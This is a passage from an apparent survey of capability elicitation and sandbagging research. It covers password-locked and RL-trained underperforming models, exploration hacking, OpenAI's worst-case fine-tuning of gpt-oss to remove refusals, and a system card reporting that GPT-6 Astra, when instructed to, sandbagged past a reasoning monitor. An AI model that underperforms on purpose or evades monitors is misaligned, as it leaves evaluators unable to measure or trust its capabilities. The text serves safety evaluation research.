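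Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Someone who needs only an accurate measure of a capability can train the model on the kind of task in the test without working out why it underperformed, but detecting sandbagging is still necessary for anyone who suspects a developer of cheating. The study had only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one set of auditors, so it cannot provide reliable detection rates. Both sandbagging models in the main contest also came from the same Llama model.

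### Underperformance learned through reinforcement learning

Because a password acts as a switch, a password-locked model's activations almost certainly differ clearly with and without it. Le and colleagues therefore also tested models trained with reinforcement learning to answer incorrectly when a prompt suggested they were being evaluated. No fixed string triggered this behaviour, and the test prompts used wordings that had not appeared in training.

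Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 85% of questions correctly without such a cue and 4% with one. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of 4% is evidence that the model could identify the right answers. An evaluator could notice this without access to the activations. Setting the activations' positions along the direction that separates the two states recovered 99% of the gap in this model, and 95% and 101% in models from two other families.

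The method did much worse when the models had learned to underperform in free-form writing rather than on multiple-choice questions. In three of four runs, no version of the change recovered the capability without damaging the text. Le and colleagues suggest that the underperformance is then spread over many tokens and doesn't show up at any single one.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to elicit a capability if the model avoids the successful attempts that training would reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist elicitation in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back their exploration when they have enough information about their training, though this does not show that they can do it successfully.

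### From trained locks to ordinary models

A lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow and therefore unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small transformers with 18 million weights that applied simple functions to lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, but still only a small number. This is some evidence that locks can be easy to undo even when they aren't added by fine-tuning, although such small models on an artificial task can't show how a large language model would behave.

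Locked models are also unusual because researchers have normally trained them to perform the hidden task well, so the right prompt produces the full capable behaviour. Many natural gaps are different. For example, LLaVA's image features identify dog breeds accurately, but Chandhok and colleagues found no setting in which the model named them well. Even if one demonstration completely unlocks a locked model, there is little reason to expect a demonstration to close a gap like LLaVA's.

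Strategic underperformance could be harder to train away, or easier to detect, than the underperformance of the models in the blind audit. A strategic model might perform well whenever it appeared to be in training, so that training had nothing to correct, and continue to underperform elsewhere. But it might also have to reason in writing about when to underperform, and auditors could find that reasoning. The models in the blind audit had learned directly when to underperform and did not need to reason about it.

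Success on locked models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real ones. Failure is more informative, since a method that misses a capability known to be present can miss others. But a failure is evidence only against the version of the method tested, as the different results for steering show. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that nobody had deliberately trained. It would need a few examples of the model performing normally, obtained without a password, and a fixed change to the activations would have to be able to reverse the underperformance.

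## Testing what a model can do before release

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The model's default behaviour is a poor guide, because developers train models to refuse such requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, scored 0% on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. They then trained a copy to comply and to be as good at biology as possible. The copy scored above 20%, their estimate for human experts.

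### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose an evaluator decides that a model would be dangerous if it could score 50% on some test. Let s(e) be the score that an elicitation method e produces, and let E be the set of methods available to the people the evaluator is worried about. The capability that matters is then

C = the highest s(e) for any e in E

If the model scores 20% when prompted, C is at least 20%. If it scores 60% after fine-tuning, C is at least 60%, and the model is over the threshold. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether fine-tuning elicited the capability or taught it, as long as the people of concern could do the same training. If they can only send the model text, fine-tuning is not in E. Whether the capability was elicited or taught then matters, because a good prompt might also bring out a latent capability but is less likely to supply a missing one.

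A fine-tuned score of 40% shows only that C is at least 40%. Concluding that the model is below the 50% threshold also requires assuming that nobody in the relevant group could raise the score by another 10 points.

Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden capability can help to estimate how much a method misses. If a method typically recovers a share r of the hidden gap, and it raised this model from 20% to 40%, the estimate of the full capability is

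20 + 20 / r

The estimate is 45% with r = 0.8 and 53% with r = 0.6. The model stays below the threshold only if the method recovers more than two thirds of the gap. The calculation assumes that the model resembles the locked ones, which is doubtful.

Chance adds further uncertainty. On a 60-question test, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 52%, so the evaluator could not rule out a true accuracy of 50% even with a perfect elicitation method.

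### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to do what an attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

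They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. They trained another for computer security on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. They reserved the professional-level challenges for testing.

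The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers also tested three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

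Training raised the score on professional computer security challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of five exercises in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training and having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but no method added more than four points. They extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

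The paper attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Only the first is elicitation, because a browser brings in information from outside the model. Neither helped in computer security, because the original model never refused those tasks and the trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Most of the trained model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early.

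### Whether this was the worst case

These results are a worst case only if no likely attacker could do much better than OpenAI. The company used its own best reinforcement learning methods, so this is plausible for most attackers in 2025. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple tools, and that further pretraining might have added knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the scores on the security challenges as probable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

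OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger from models already available. The comparison was conservative in one respect, since Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of its open-weight competitors. They also point out that this argument has a weakness, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

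Three outside reviewers commented on the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it declined to rerun every test making several attempts at each task and keeping the best one, because it expected little improvement.

METR (2025) submitted 17 of the recommendations and thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account.

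METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI did not reveal its internal thresholds for High capability or explain how it had chosen them, though OpenAI said it had set them in advance. This weakens the comparison with o3. According to METR, o3 had already exceeded expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in published laboratory protocols. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that falls just short of o3 is close to the threshold or well below it.

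OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

### Cheap elicitation and public weights

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, add safeguards and withdraw access, but can do none of this once the weights are public. Anyone can then fine-tune the model and publish the modified version, so others can use it without repeating the work. People have already released "uncensored" versions of several open models that no longer refuse requests.

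How hard it is to bring out a capability therefore matters a great deal. Almost anyone could write a few demonstrations or train a hundred parameters, whereas Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their biology datasets. But removing refusals, which accounted for part of the improvement, is much easier than assembling those datasets.

Developers can try to keep a model from acquiring a capability by filtering its pretraining data. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain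 little by adding such data back. Halving the data also seems to have left most of the measured capability in place.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why public weights make it harder to defend an upper bound on what people could do with a model. To set such a bound, an evaluator employs a red team to play the attackers and argues that the team is more capable than the attackers it represents. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. Better elicitation methods may appear later, but a developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test and respond. After an open release, the developer can repeat the test but can't take the model back, and no red team can stand in for all future research.

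An upper bound can therefore go out of date while the weights stay the same. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how quickly this might happen. For each amount of pretraining computation, they found the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceeded, then checked whether this limit held for later models. It was fairly stable on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on mathematics. Some of that rise may come from newer base models rather than better fine-tuning of old ones. Base models were close to the limit on a broad knowledge test but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so later methods may improve reasoning more than knowledge.

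### When the model itself might hold back

Redwood Research separately considers a second problem, that a model may perform worse in an evaluation than in use. The simplest remedy is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. One such model can be used for many tests.

Before relying on general training to be helpful alone, the evaluator has to list the ways the model might underperform. It might be averse to harmful tasks, imitate an average person's performance, or sandbag. General training should remove any habit that also appears during that training, which probably includes an aversion to harm if some of the training tasks are dangerous. But a model could sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and general training would then never correct it. The evaluator needs other evidence that this is unlikely.

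Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test: the model is unable to work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or it does worse on harder questions in the usual way. The last two are little help for unfamiliar skills. For example, nobody knows how well a model should be able to change its own activations to fool a probe.

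Redwood Research judged that models at the time of writing were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this harder to assume for newer models. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag.

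If an evaluator can't rule out sandbagging, Redwood Research recommends fine-tuning the model on the dangerous capability in question. This should work if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the training is effective enough to change its behaviour. Each condition can fail:

- An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags on just one of the test tasks, as Oak did in the blind audit, training may never correct it.
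- Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do in its own way. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model trained to copy people might give up a strategy that suits it better.
- A model may be able to tell text written by a person from its own. It could then imitate demonstrations during training and still underperform when it writes freely.
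- There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may avoid the successful attempts that reinforcement learning would reward.

Redwood Research expects supervised training to remove sandbagging in many cases, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that should take few examples to learn. It considers tests on locked models the best way to check this. Such tests can only show that a method recovers capabilities researchers already know how to bring out, so they can't detect a capability that nobody has unlocked.

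### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

An evaluator may also want to measure how far a behaviour is from a model's default. One way is to train a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in the frozen model's input, like the prefix in Li and colleagues' probing experiments. The distance is the smallest number of trained vectors that produces the behaviour. Repeating one token takes a single vector even in a small model, while playing chess or finding a path through a maze could take many.

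In one test, researchers used soft prompts to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a small open model. A 64-vector prompt lowered its average loss on ordinary text from 2.334 to 2.294, and a 16-vector prompt achieved 94% of that reduction. The chat behaviour was therefore a fairly small departure from ordinary text prediction.

Every typed prompt of 16 tokens corresponds to a soft prompt of 16 vectors. If training finds the best possible soft prompt of that length, no typed prompt of the same length can do better. This would put an upper bound on what people can elicit by typing alone, but training may miss the best soft prompt, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. The bound also doesn't apply to anyone who can fine-tune the weights.

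A soft prompt, like a shift adapter, can store new content, so testing with one can overstate what the model already holds. In a model with activations of 2,048 numbers, a soft prompt of 16 vectors has 32,768 trained numbers, nearly as many as a shift adapter has on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### What a probe can and cannot add

A probe can help an evaluator detect a misleadingly low score. If a model refuses questions about a hazardous subject, or answers them badly, a linear probe on the model's activations may still separate correct from incorrect answers. The evaluator then has a reason to try fine-tuning, and the probe test doesn't require the model to write anything dangerous.

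Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and a dangerous task usually requires many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model can't correct its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps, that is 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. Real tasks may allow retries, which improve the odds, but a probe doesn't measure the model's reliability or its ability to recover from errors. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did well on written biology questions but fell short on faulty protocols, so knowledge tests alone would have overstated its ability.

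A failed probe does not set an upper bound on what a model can do either, especially if the model has a browser and may be able to look up information it hasn't stored.

### Elicitation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 release using prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI describes the resulting scores as a lower bound and warns that fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capability.

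A lower bound on a model's capability is enough to show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" capability in computer security, the level above High. In one test on recently disclosed software flaws, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported before. But a test can overstate a capability if its answers are in the training data. Astra scored 100% on an older set of flaws, and OpenAI thinks its memory of past flaws may have inflated the score.

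Refusals can make a model score lower than its actual capability. For its biology tests, OpenAI used probes to identify refusals and counted every refused question as correct. The table compares the adjusted and unadjusted scores, in percent.

| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold based on experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
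| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Knowledge rarely written down | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment changes the verdict only on the third test, where the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers and 6 errors out of 60 questions. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. It bounds how much ability refusals could hide, but not how much fine-tuning might improve Astra's performance on the questions it got wrong.

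OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra was below Critical in biology, which is a claim about the most the model could do. It used four tests of biological prediction and ran a helpful-only version of the model on three of them. That version did slightly better than the standard one on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and no score reached the threshold. Refusals therefore don't explain the low scores. Astra might still score higher after training on the tasks themselves, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

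Astra exceeded the expert thresholds on three of the four tests in the table, all except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. By METR's account, o3 had also exceeded expert scores on three of four biology tests, again all except ProtocolQA, but OpenAI placed it below High. The two sets of tests were not identical, and o3 fell short on the unpublished protocols but Astra did not. These differences may justify the different classifications, but METR found no published rule that people outside OpenAI could use to check them.
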